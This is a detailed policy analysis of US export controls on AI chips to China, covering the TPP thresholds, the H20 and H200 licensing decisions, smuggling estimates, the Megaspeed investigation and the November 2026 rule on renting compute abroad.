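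The most disputed question is how much of the catching up is due to distillation. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions or tasks and trains its own model on the answers. The answers serve as examples of good work, which saves much of the trial and error that the original developer paid for. Distillation requires access to the stronger model but not many chips, so chip controls do little to prevent it. Anthropic argues that Chinese labs have come close only because of talent, loopholes in the export controls and "large-scale distillation attacks" on American companies. As a competitor, it has reasons to stress theft and loopholes over skill. Some people who spoke to AI Proem thought building on DeepSeek's open model was a more efficient way of copying than distillation.

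American efforts to stop distillation may soon provide better evidence of how much it has helped Chinese models. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) lists export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the pressures that could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. If the lag grows while China's compute keeps pace, distillation probably mattered a lot.

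A developer can make distillation harder by closing accounts that send suspicious numbers of questions, or by hiding the model's detailed reasoning and showing only the final answer. But a determined copier can spread its questions over thousands of accounts or buy access through resellers, and many of the questions look like those of ordinary customers. Holding the model back altogether is more effective, but the developer then earns nothing from it. Distillation can bring a copier close to the leading developer but is a poor way to overtake it.

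### What Chinese developers say

Chinese developers have been fairly open about their lack of chips. Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, said that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." The Institute for Progress (IFP) has quoted this remark in support of tighter controls. Hudson Institute notes that leaders at Alibaba and Tencent have also described limited access to chips. In January 2026, eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reported that Chinese technology leaders were playing down expectations that their country would pull ahead.

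These statements deserve some weight because Beijing wants to show that the controls have failed, and a company raising money would rather not tell investors that it lacks a key input. But a company can also use a shortage to excuse a weak product. None of the statements indicates how much better the models would be with more chips.

A leaked transcript of remarks by Liang gives more detail on DeepSeek's own computing resources and compares Huawei's systems with Nvidia's GB300, according to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*. Tech Buzz China also examines a claim by Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. If that is true, Chinese hardware can already support large training runs, and the main constraint is the number of chips. Meituan's model would still be much smaller than Kimi K3, which has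 2.8 trillion parameters, and a model's size doesn't show how good it is.

Lack of money is the main alternative explanation for the shortage. Brookings attributes the shortage, especially at startups, to both export controls and limited capital. Liang's remark may be true of DeepSeek, which grew out of a successful hedge fund, but not of its competitors.

### What the gap can show about the controls

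Export controls are only one cause of the model gap. A rough estimate of their effect starts from the price of compute. The AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that the controls make compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies, so a fixed budget buys 1/1.6 as much. Putting 1.6 into the formula gives a lag of about four months if compute grows fourfold a year, or a little over two if shared methods also improve threefold a year. China's lower spending matters more, since spending a quarter as much produces a 12-month lag at the same fourfold growth, before any allowance for better methods.

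Four months probably understates the effect of the controls as a whole. The estimate assumes that Chinese companies can buy as many chips as they can afford, but Liang and others complain that they can't. If they are right, some of the low spending is an effect of the controls. A lack of chips also reduces the revenue that companies could spend on more chips. Wang writes that many Chinese researchers move to the United States partly because they get much more compute there. Even so, if all the controls together add about four months to China's lag, the earlier break-even example's assumption that banning a single chip, the H20, adds three months looks high.

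Trends over time are inconclusive. UK AISI found that the lag in hacking narrowed from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026, while Epoch AI's average lag for open-weight models rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. The controls changed several times over this period, as did the methods, the budgets and the tests.

The quality of a country's best model also reflects only part of what compute provides. RAND predicted in the spring of 2025 that China would probably match American models that year, but argued that this would matter less than America's larger stock of chips. China did not catch up on Epoch AI's index, but the argument about chips has held up. Parrack goes further, arguing that a country with more compute can run more AI researchers and experiments at once, and can put more AI workers into its economy and, if necessary, its military.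 A country with nine times as much compute as another would therefore have a large advantage even if their models were equally good. This means that export controls could have a large effect even if the model gap closed.

For the goal of keeping dangerous abilities from China's military, by contrast, what a model can do matters more than how far it trails. Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3 on security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working one-click exploits for roughly $1,000 each. GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the frontier in hacking, and anyone can download it.

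## Where to set the limit on chips sold to China

American companies now have a realistic chance of getting a licence to sell China AI chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200. BIS applies a presumption of denial to the newer B200, which is more than twice as powerful. BIS first set such a limit in October 2022 and has changed it several times since, twice because Nvidia had designed a chip to fall just below it.

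### What a limit can measure

TPP measures a chip's arithmetic performance but not its memory or its links to other chips. The H200 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 989 × 16, or about 15,800. AMD's nearest equivalent, the MI325X, performs about 1,307 trillion and has a TPP of 20,900. The B200 performs 2,250 trillion, for a TPP of 36,000. TPP excludes the doubled speeds that chipmakers often advertise, which a chip reaches only when half the numbers it multiplies are zeros.

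The table gives rounded figures from the makers' specifications.

| Chip | TPP | Links to other chips (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 5,000 | 600 | 2,000 |
| Nvidia A800 (made for China) | 5,000 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,800 | 900 | 3,350 |
| Nvidia H800 (made for China) | 15,800 | 400 | 3,350 |
| Nvidia H20 (made for China) | 2,370 | 900 | 4,000 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 900 | 4,800 |
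| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 900 | 6,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 1,800 | 8,000 |

Limiting the performance of each chip doesn't cap a country's total compute, because buyers can order more of a weaker chip. Matching the peak arithmetic speed of one H200 takes 6.7 H20s. Those H20s draw almost four times as much electricity as the H200, and a job spread over more chips loses more time to communication between them. A performance limit therefore makes compute more expensive. Only a limit on volume directly restricts the amount, and BIS did not set one for China until 2026.

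### The first line and the chips that fitted under it

The October 2022 rule required a licence only for chips that met both of two thresholds, 4,800 on the measure of computing performance that BIS later named TPP and 600 GB/s for links to other chips. The A100 met both, though it only narrowly exceeded the first. Nvidia slowed the A100's links to 400 GB/s, kept its computing performance the same and sold the result to China as the A800. It did the same with the H100 and sold that version as the H800, which had more than three times the threshold TPP.

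Good engineers can work around slow links between chips. DeepSeek trained V3, the base model for R1, on 2,048 H800s and wrote its own low-level code to keep the chips busy while they exchanged data.

In October 2023 BIS dropped the condition on links, so a TPP of 4,800 was enough to require a licence. It also added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without it, a designer could replace one large chip with several small ones, each under the TPP limit, and let the customer wire them together. Splitting a chip this way lowers the TPP of each piece but doesn't change the density. A chip with a TPP below 4,800 still needed a licence if its TPP was at least 2,400 and its density at least 1.6, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its density at least 3.2.

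Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368, just below the 2,400 threshold. Its area of about 814 square millimetres gave it a density of 2.9, below the 3.2 threshold.

### The H20 ban and its reversal

The 2023 rule had no threshold for memory, and Nvidia gave the H20 faster memory than the H100, which made the H20 well suited to inference. In April 2025 BIS told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip with similar memory or interconnect speeds.

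The Trump administration reversed course that summer. By late August a few of Nvidia's Chinese customers had licences, but Nvidia had booked no H20 revenue from China for the quarter, according to Fortune (2025). It had sold some of its leftover H20s in other countries, so Nvidia can sometimes sell elsewhere the chips it is blocked from selling to China. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the US government had published no regulation requiring the 15% share of sales it wanted in return for the licences.

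By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the H20. China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged security risks in the chip, which Nvidia denied. In the quarter to October 2025, Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s, according to VectorShift's summary of its earnings call. When the ban began, Nvidia had expected to lose $8 billion of H20 sales in a single quarter. The company blamed geopolitics and stronger Chinese competition for the missing orders.

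### The January 2026 rule

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added a second, higher set of thresholds for chip exports to China. The older thresholds still determine which chips need a licence, but applications now get case-by-case review if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. BIS evidently set these limits to fit two existing products, the MI325X and the H200. The MI325X is within half a percent of the TPP limit and the H200 is about a quarter below it, while the B200 exceeds it by about 70%.

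BIS also tried to stop companies from designing new chips to fit the limit. Case-by-case review covers only chips that were on sale in the United States when the rule came out. A company may send China and Macau no more than half as much of a product as it has shipped to American customers, which rules out chips made only for China. An independent American laboratory must test each shipment before it leaves, usually by sampling, to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the application states.

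The 50% cap is looser than it sounds because it is measured against all American shipments since the product's launch, which makes it most generous for an old chip that has sold well. It also applies to each product separately, so AMD gets its own allowance for the MI325X. The preamble to the rule describes the cap in units, but the regulation counts total TPP. The two measures give the same limit unless a company sells China a slower version.

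The exporter must also certify that its Chinese sales will not delay any American order or divert factory capacity from chips for American users. This is a strong promise during a shortage. VectorShift records that Nvidia named memory and factory capacity among its constraints in November 2025, and every H200 uses high-bandwidth memory that could go into a newer chip. The diversion clause covers processor factories but not memory, though the exporter would still break the first part of the promise if a memory shortage delayed an American order.

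Other conditions concern the buyer. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military use, describe the buyer's security and list any remote users in China, Russia and several other countries. If the buyer rents out the chips, neither it nor its customers may share the parameters of models trained on them with anyone not named in the licence, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this rule would stop a developer from publishing an open-weight model trained on rented H200s, though it's hard to see how BIS could enforce that in China.

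Case-by-case review applies only to chips shipped from the United States to users in China or Macau. Shipping a chip directly from Taiwan to China, or to a Chinese company's data centre in a third country, still faces a presumption of denial. Chips made in Taiwan must therefore pass through the United States on their way to China, which makes the testing possible and lets the US government collect money.

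### The 25% duty

Trump said in December 2025 that the United States would take 25% of H200 sales to China. Charging that share directly would have been legally risky, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for licence applications. The administration taxes the chips on their way into the country instead:

1. TSMC makes the processors in Taiwan, and the finished chips enter the United States for testing.
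2. The importer pays a 25% duty on their declared value. The duty rests on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which allows tariffs on imports that threaten national security.
3. The chips pass the test and leave for China under their licence.

The January 2026 order that created the duty covers chips in narrow performance ranges around the H200 and the MI325X and exempts chips for American data centres.

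The duty could undermine the case for selling. If Nvidia adds it to the price, the H200 becomes more expensive relative to Huawei's chips and less likely to win customers away from Huawei. The duty also gives the government a financial interest in approving licences that it should judge on security grounds, though the sums are small so far. The duty would raise at most $600 million on $2.4 billion of sales, Nvidia's total in China in the quarter to October 2026.

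### Requests, approvals and deliveries

Licensing data are normally secret, but in November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee used a power in the Export Control Reform Act to publish data on AI chip licenses. Companies had asked to sell China 3.4 million AI chips, and BIS had approved 879,868 of them, or 26% (House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026); Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026)). The approvals ran from December 2025 through May 2026 (Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026)).

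Applicants probably asked for more chips than their customers would have bought. At an assumed price of $25,000 to $30,000 each, 3.4 million chips would cost $85 billion to $102 billion, around five times what Alibaba invests in a year. An applicant that expects BIS to cut its request has an incentive to inflate it.

The approvals went mostly to large internet companies. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists 75,000 Nvidia chips each for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. AMD received approval to sell 75,000 chips each to the ride-hailing company DiDi, the video company Kuaishou, and subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent. The repeated figure of 75,000 suggests that BIS capped each buyer at that number of chips from each supplier.

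Analysts and politicians disagree about how carefully BIS reviewed the applications. According to Inquisitr, Stacy Rasgon of the research firm Bernstein took the approval of about one in four requested chips as a sign that BIS was not approving requests automatically. That would be stronger evidence if the requests had been realistic. The committee's top Democrat, Gregory Meeks, said BIS seemed to approve licences "with little scrutiny". Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as "low" in every application, although Nvidia's applications named two companies that the committee's chairman calls suspected smuggling fronts. BIS replied that several agencies take part in its decisions.

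On 11 May 2026, BIS's tables still marked these transactions "Approved, not shipped", and Beijing had not formally approved the imports. Beijing evidently relented a little afterwards, because Nvidia began to deliver, but the quantities were still trivial in July. In the quarter to October, Nvidia's sales of H200s and related chips in China came to $2.4 billion, about 2% of its data-centre revenue. That would be 80,000 to 96,000 chips at the same assumed price. Nvidia then stopped shipping H200s to China, though it still held licences (Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*).

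The halt in shipments is better evidence than Nvidia's outlook that its data-centre sales in China will be close to zero for now. The current outlook excludes those sales, but so did the outlook for the quarter to October, when they came to $2.4 billion.

### Do sales keep China dependent?

The argument for selling is that in a few years it would leave Huawei with worse chips than a ban would. Most AI developers write programs for Nvidia's chips using a set of tools called CUDA, and moving to Huawei's chips means rewriting and testing much of that work. If Chinese developers can buy good Nvidia chips, few will switch. Huawei then loses revenue that it could spend on research and customers who would find the faults in its software.

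Chinese officials seem to find this argument at least partly convincing. They discouraged companies from buying the H20 and held up the H200 for months, even though Chinese developers complained about a shortage of compute. That makes most sense if officials think buying from Nvidia would set back Chinese chipmakers.

But the same conduct makes the strategy hard to carry out, because Beijing decides how many of the chips Washington allows will enter China. It can admit enough to ease shortages at its most important developers and refuse the rest to protect Huawei's market. The chips that arrive will therefore tend to be the ones that help China most and hurt Huawei least. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has estimated the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year. Nvidia's sales there in the quarter to October, its best under the new policy, were less than a fifth of that rate.

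It's also unclear how many Huawei chips an H200 now displaces. Huawei produces about 1/25 as much compute as Nvidia. If it can sell everything it makes, an imported H200 adds to China's compute without taking an order from Huawei. The argument from dependence would be stronger if Chinese factories made more chips than their customers wanted, because each import could then take a sale from Huawei. The argument already partly applies to software, since a developer that gets both kinds of chip may assign its best engineers to work on Nvidia's.

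Washington has also given Chinese companies good reason not to depend on American chips. In 2025 alone, it reversed its position on the H20 and then approved the much stronger H200. A company that plans its data centres years ahead cannot safely assume that the next decision will favour it. A steady policy of selling older chips might have kept more Chinese customers, but Washington has not tried one since 2022.

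### How much the chips would narrow the gap

Opponents of sales argue that the H200 gives Chinese developers what they lack, a chip fast enough for large training runs, and that China funds its own chip industry whether or not the US sells to it. Beijing's reluctance to accept the chips counts somewhat against this argument, since a government desperate for compute would have taken them. But Chinese companies clearly wanted the chips, even if some of their requests were inflated, and Beijing can give up some compute now in the hope of having more later. Beijing has also had an alternative, because Chinese companies rent chips abroad.

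How many chips China gets matters more than whether they help it at all. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent and an MI325X as about 1.3, so the approved chips total roughly a million H100-equivalents. That is about as much computing power as Chinese companies rent abroad, and half of what Broadcom shipped to Google in one quarter.

This makes IAPS's estimate that 890,000 H200s would raise China's processing power by more than 250% look too high, at least if it refers to China's whole stock. The estimate implies that China would otherwise have at most 356,000 H100-equivalents, so the United States, with five to nine times as much, would have about 1.8 million to 3.2 million. Broadcom's shipments alone would reach that in one or two quarters. The percentage makes more sense as a comparison with the compute China would add from its own production in 2026.

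Converting compute into months gives another estimate. If American compute grows fourfold a year, extra chips shorten China's lag by 12 × ln(1 + new chips ÷ existing stock) ÷ ln(4) months. Nobody has a firm count of China's existing stock, so the table shows results for three possible values.

| H100-equivalents delivered | China already has 1 million | 2 million | 4 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 (roughly Nvidia's recent deliveries) | 0.8 months | 0.4 months | 0.2 months |
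| 1 million (everything approved) | 6.0 months | 3.5 months | 1.9 months |
| 3.4 million (everything requested, counted as H200s) | 12.8 months | 8.6 months | 5.3 months |

The last two columns seem more realistic. Broadcom's figures suggest that the American stock is well above ten million, and a fifth to a ninth of that is more than one million. On that basis, the chips delivered so far have shortened China's lag by a week or two, and delivering everything approved would shorten it by two to three and a half months. If shared methods also triple the value of compute every year, all these reductions shrink by a little under half.

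A single batch of chips also matters less as time passes. If China's stock grew from two million to eight million in a year, a million extra H200s would be worth one month instead of three and a half. The danger in the January rule is that sales would continue year after year, under a cap that rises with each American purchase. If sales were unrestricted, even the Institute for Progress's mildest estimate has America's advantage in new compute falling from 21 times to 6.7 times in one year, which means China would add about three times as much as it would without imports.

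The case for a tighter cap is therefore fairly good. By IAPS's figures, half the current cap would still allow about 445,000 H200s, several times what Nvidia has delivered. Halving it would cost Nvidia little as long as Beijing keeps most of the chips out, and would limit the damage if Beijing suddenly let them in. The main argument against a low cap is that it rules out the large sales needed to make China dependent on US chips, but Beijing seems unlikely to permit such sales anyway.

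### The bills in Congress

Congress is close to taking some of these decisions away from the president. The AI Overwatch Act is one of three export control bills in the House's final version of the annual defence bill, which, as of 9 December, Congress was on track to pass within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The other two cover chip tracking and chipmaking tools.

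Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI Overwatch Act in December 2025, after Trump approved sales of the H200 to China. The draft applied to any processor at least as capable as the H20 (Bloomberg Government, *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval*, 2025). David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, opposed it (Reuters, *House GOP Pushes Bill to Control AI Chip Shipments to China*, 2026), but Mast's committee advanced it in January 2026. When congressional leaders moved to put the three bills into the defence bill in July, Beijing called them a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

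As introduced, the bill reuses the 2023 TPP and density thresholds and closes the gap that allowed sales of the H20. PolicyRisk's *AI OVERWATCH Act* lists further triggers: a memory bandwidth of 1,400 GB/s, an interconnect bandwidth of 1,100 GB/s, or a combined 1,700 GB/s. The H20 far exceeds the memory limit. The bill exempts chips that their makers neither design nor market for data centres. This spares ordinary gaming chips, but companies could also design new chips to qualify for the exemption.

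The version that leaders agreed in December would ban, for at least 18 months, sales to China of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips (Faisal 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The ban would change little at first, because BIS already presumes it will deny licences for the B200. Its main effect would be to stop a president from trading Blackwell sales for concessions from Beijing.

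The 30-day review is weaker than it looks. Under the bill as introduced, Congress blocks a sale by passing a joint resolution, which the president can veto, so opponents would normally need two-thirds of both houses to stop a sale the president wants. A stricter bill that Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi introduced in August 2025 would bar any shipment until Congress passed a resolution allowing it (congress.wiki). That would amount to a ban in most years, since Congress rarely passes anything quickly. Krishnamoorthi's bill is not among the three in the defence package.

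The GAIN AI Act would have required chipmakers to serve American customers before they exported advanced chips to China, but Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support, and Congress left it out of the 2025 defence bill. The January rule's certificate of sufficient supply has a similar purpose, but it is easier to undo than a law would be, because BIS can drop the requirement without Congress.

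## Closing the routes around the chip limit

Chinese companies have two ways to use American AI chips that BIS won't let them buy. One is diversion, where someone obtains the chips for a buyer in another country and then smuggles them into China. The other is remote access, where the Chinese company rents chips located abroad over a network. Renting was generally legal until 19 November 2026, when BIS began to require licences for chips going to data centres that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies.

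The old exemption for remote access predates the AI boom. BIS advised in January 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to a note by the law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The customer received the results of its calculations but not the hardware. A developer training a model needs only the results, so a limit on chip sales is much less effective if the developer can rent the same chips in Malaysia.

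### How much compute gets through

Estimates of smuggling start from known cases. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute.

Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. On the export side, it added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then discounted the doubtful claims and scaled up the rest to account for undetected cases, which gave a median of about 530,000. On the Chinese side, it multiplied the likely number of black-market sellers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each might sell in a year, which gave about 700,000. The final figure combines the two estimates and depends heavily on the share of smuggling assumed to be detected. Epoch AI's central guess is a quarter, based partly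 on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, but it allows for a range of 10% to 80%.

The chip research firm SemiAnalysis has a higher and more recent figure. In *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) wrote that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. Headline writers converted this to as many as 1.5 million chips, which assumes one kilowatt each. With the rest of the server included, each H100 draws about 1.3 kilowatts and each B200 about 1.8, so 1.5 gigawatts is about 1.2 million H100s or 830,000 B200s.

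| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for a New American Security | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000–800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000–1.6 million |
| Patel and colleagues | To November 2026 | 1.5 gigawatts, or roughly 1.2–1.9 million H100-equivalents | None given |

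The top three estimates are fairly close, but this is weak confirmation because they share assumptions. ChinaTalk started from the Center for a New American Security's figure, and Epoch AI took much of its resale model from the same study.

SemiAnalysis used different evidence, most of it private, though it has published some of the trade statistics. According to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports sending. China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it shipped them, so the difference consists of servers that passed through other countries. Many of those are ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. But the ones that came through Malaysia and Indonesia were worth $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, roughly the price of a server with eight advanced AI chips.

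SemiAnalysis estimates this trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 a server, that would buy 27,500 servers containing 220,000 chips, which would draw about 0.4 gigawatts. The public data therefore support about a quarter of the 1.5 gigawatts. The rest depends on trade in earlier years and on SemiAnalysis's private sources, including its belief that the largest flow goes through the United States.

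Most of the court cases are still allegations. In the largest, prosecutors say that employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, sent $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that passed most of them on to China. The indictment explicitly traces only $510 million of servers there. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, identifies the reported recipient as OBON, a Bangkok firm. OBON's servers would have needed over 100 megawatts of data-centre power, and Thailand has only a few hundred in total. In Singapore, the head of Aperia, one of Nvidia's first cloud partners in the region, has pleaded not guilty to running a smuggling operation. Chinese financing filings describe Moonshot as renting banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor, but Moonshot disputes the filings.

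Rented compute is even harder to count. The figure of about 1 million H100-equivalents this year comes from press reports, and BIS gave no estimate when it announced the November rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). Cloud companies could calculate the amount from their own records, but they publish no such figure.

On rough figures, smuggling and renting chips matter more than the H200 sales. Epoch AI's estimate implies that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 1.3 million without the smuggled chips. Adding a million rented ones brings the total to 3 million. Going from 1.3 million to 3 million shortens China's lag by about seven months if American compute grows fourfold a year, or by about four months if shared methods also triple the value of compute each year. If China received all the H200s and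 other chips that BIS has approved, they would shorten the lag by two to three and a half months, assuming fourfold growth alone. Grunewald similarly estimates that smuggled and rented chips make up almost half of China's AI compute.

### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that Nvidia accepted as an official cloud partner, may have used both routes. It bought Nvidia servers, put them in data centres in South-East Asia and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which was generally legal. US officials suspect that it also sent chips to China, which would have been illegal.

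The Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026) described the Megaspeed investigation in a joint statement on 16 November. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents inspected the company with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. Nobody had reported charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia by 11 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026).

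The main dispute is over about 50,000 chips. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, by November 2025, and that an audit by Nvidia found only about 86,000. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had found "substantially" all the chips after visiting more warehouses, but didn't say how many were there. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

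In November 2026 one of Nvidia's newest server racks reportedly turned up at a Shanghai site linked to Megaspeed, which adds to the suspicion but doesn't settle the matter. The manufacturer, Gigabyte, said it had shipped the rack to Malaysia in late 2025 as a licensed sample, according to Voltgrid News' *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample* (2026). Nobody has confirmed how the rack got to China, but if Gigabyte is right, the licence did not keep it out.

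Officials and the press also disagree about why the investigation changed hands. The New York Times reported that Commerce stopped work after Nvidia's general counsel emailed the agents in August 2025, saying that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had given permission for the contact. According to *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026), the agents declined to meet the lawyer, Kessler told them to follow the rules, and the Justice Department then asked Commerce to pause. The joint statement doesn't mention the emails. The order of events is compatible with improper pressure, but also with prosecutors taking over a case that had become criminal.

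The October 2022 export controls left Chinese firms two legal ways to get advanced AI chips. They could buy Nvidia's A800 and H800, which were designed to fall within the limits, or buy restricted chips through subsidiaries abroad. The October 2023 rules covered both Nvidia chips and extended licence requirements to overseas subsidiaries of companies headquartered in China. Smuggling continued. "Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority", a 2025 report from the Center for a New American Security, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.

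The 86,000 chips that Nvidia found may matter more for policy than the 50,000 it couldn't find, because Megaspeed could lawfully rent the ones it found to Chinese companies. Epoch AI assumes the missing chips are mostly B200s. If the found chips are similar, they amount to about 190,000 H100-equivalents.

### What the November 2026 rule requires

The rule controls the supply of chips to data centres, though some reports describe it as treating remote access itself as an export. Before shipping AI chips or servers to a data centre abroad, a supplier has to work through these questions:

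1. Who will use the chips? The rule covers use by companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.
2. How much compute will those companies get? The supplier needs a licence if the amount exceeds 12,000,000 TPP in total.
3. Does the data centre share its work with others? "Linked data centres", which are networked to operate as one, count together.
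4. What will the chips do? Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos or products for users, are exempt.

The supplier needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" that the chips are for such a data centre. Under US export law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that they are, so a supplier can't protect itself by not asking. BIS reviews the applications case by case.

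The threshold is about 758 H200s or 333 B200s, so five racks of 72 B200s would exceed it. The H800s that DeepSeek used to train V3 amount to 2.7 times the threshold. That training run took about two months and would take about five months on the largest cluster that needs no licence.

The rule also covers chips already abroad. A change in who uses a chip or what it is used for can count as a transfer under the export regulations, even if the chip never moves. An operator that starts renting above the threshold to Chinese customers therefore needs a licence, even if it took no part in the original sale. An operator that was already doing so has until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's assertions about the legal status of past deployments contestable. But a cloud company that expects to buy more Nvidia chips has a strong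 reason to comply, however the courts might rule.

To limit diversion, the rule also requires suppliers to get a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is. The commerce secretary can add more countries. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports the shipments, but they still need a licence if they rent above the threshold to Chinese companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security also threatens import restrictions and tighter export rules against countries that tolerate evasion.

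BIS normally drafts chip rules and other agencies comment on them, but the Treasury and the National Security Council led the work on this one. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, saw this as proof that Commerce had resisted the rule "to the bitter end", according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. If he is right, an agency that resisted the rule now has to enforce it and decide the licence applications.

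### The threshold, the customer and the country

A lower threshold would be harder to evade but would affect many more ordinary customers. At a tenth of the current threshold, renting ten eight-chip servers to a Chinese company would require a licence, and cloud companies would have to investigate who owns small startups. At ten times the current threshold, a Chinese developer could rent almost 7,600 H200s without a licence and repeat DeepSeek's V3 training run in about two weeks. The current threshold seems a reasonable compromise, since it leaves room for research and small models but is far below the roughly 100,000 chips used in a large American training run.

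The definition of linked data centres matters at least as much as the threshold itself. Splitting a training run between unconnected sites is very hard, but a company can easily serve its users from many small sites. Still, replacing all the compute that Chinese companies now rent would take more than 1,300 unlinked sites, each just under the threshold. The loophole is therefore more useful to a single service than to the Chinese industry as a whole.

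The exemption for recommender systems looks like the weaker spot. Chips that rank videos can also train language models, and a data-centre operator can't easily tell which its customer is doing. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, needs enormous recommender systems and also develops leading AI models, so the exemption suits a company in its position very well.

Rules based on the customer target the right thing, but they depend on knowing who the customer is. Megaspeed was legally Singaporean, but Alibaba had reportedly lent it money and taken its Malaysian business as collateral, and reporters who visited its Singapore office found two employees. Rules based on the country are easier to apply because the destination is on the shipping documents, but they burden honest buyers, and smugglers can move to another country. BIS was probably right to use both, since each covers some of what the other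 misses.

Neither covers data centres inside the United States. Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies can legally build data centres there and use them from abroad. The new rule doesn't apply to these chips because they are never exported. This may be the largest gap, since American cloud companies hold about 80% of the world's advanced AI compute, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*

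### Location checks and inspectors

Location verification lets a seller find out whether a chip is where the buyer said it would be. In the usual proposal, a server at a known location sends the chip a coded question, and the delay before the reply limits how far away the chip can be. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within two milliseconds of the question being sent, the chip must be within 200 kilometres of the server.

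Nvidia says it will require location checks for cloud companies outside the United States, but it has given no start date, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China. But a location check can't show who is using the chip, so it doesn't prevent renting. It also flags a chip only after it has gone missing, and someone then has to investigate.

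BIS has few people to do that. Congress gave the whole bureau about $191 million in fiscal year 2024, and the bureau had only about a dozen export control officers abroad. Its budget has probably grown since, but the November joint statement lists only cases and fines, not the number of investigators. Seventeen people have faced charges in six chip-smuggling investigations under the current administration.

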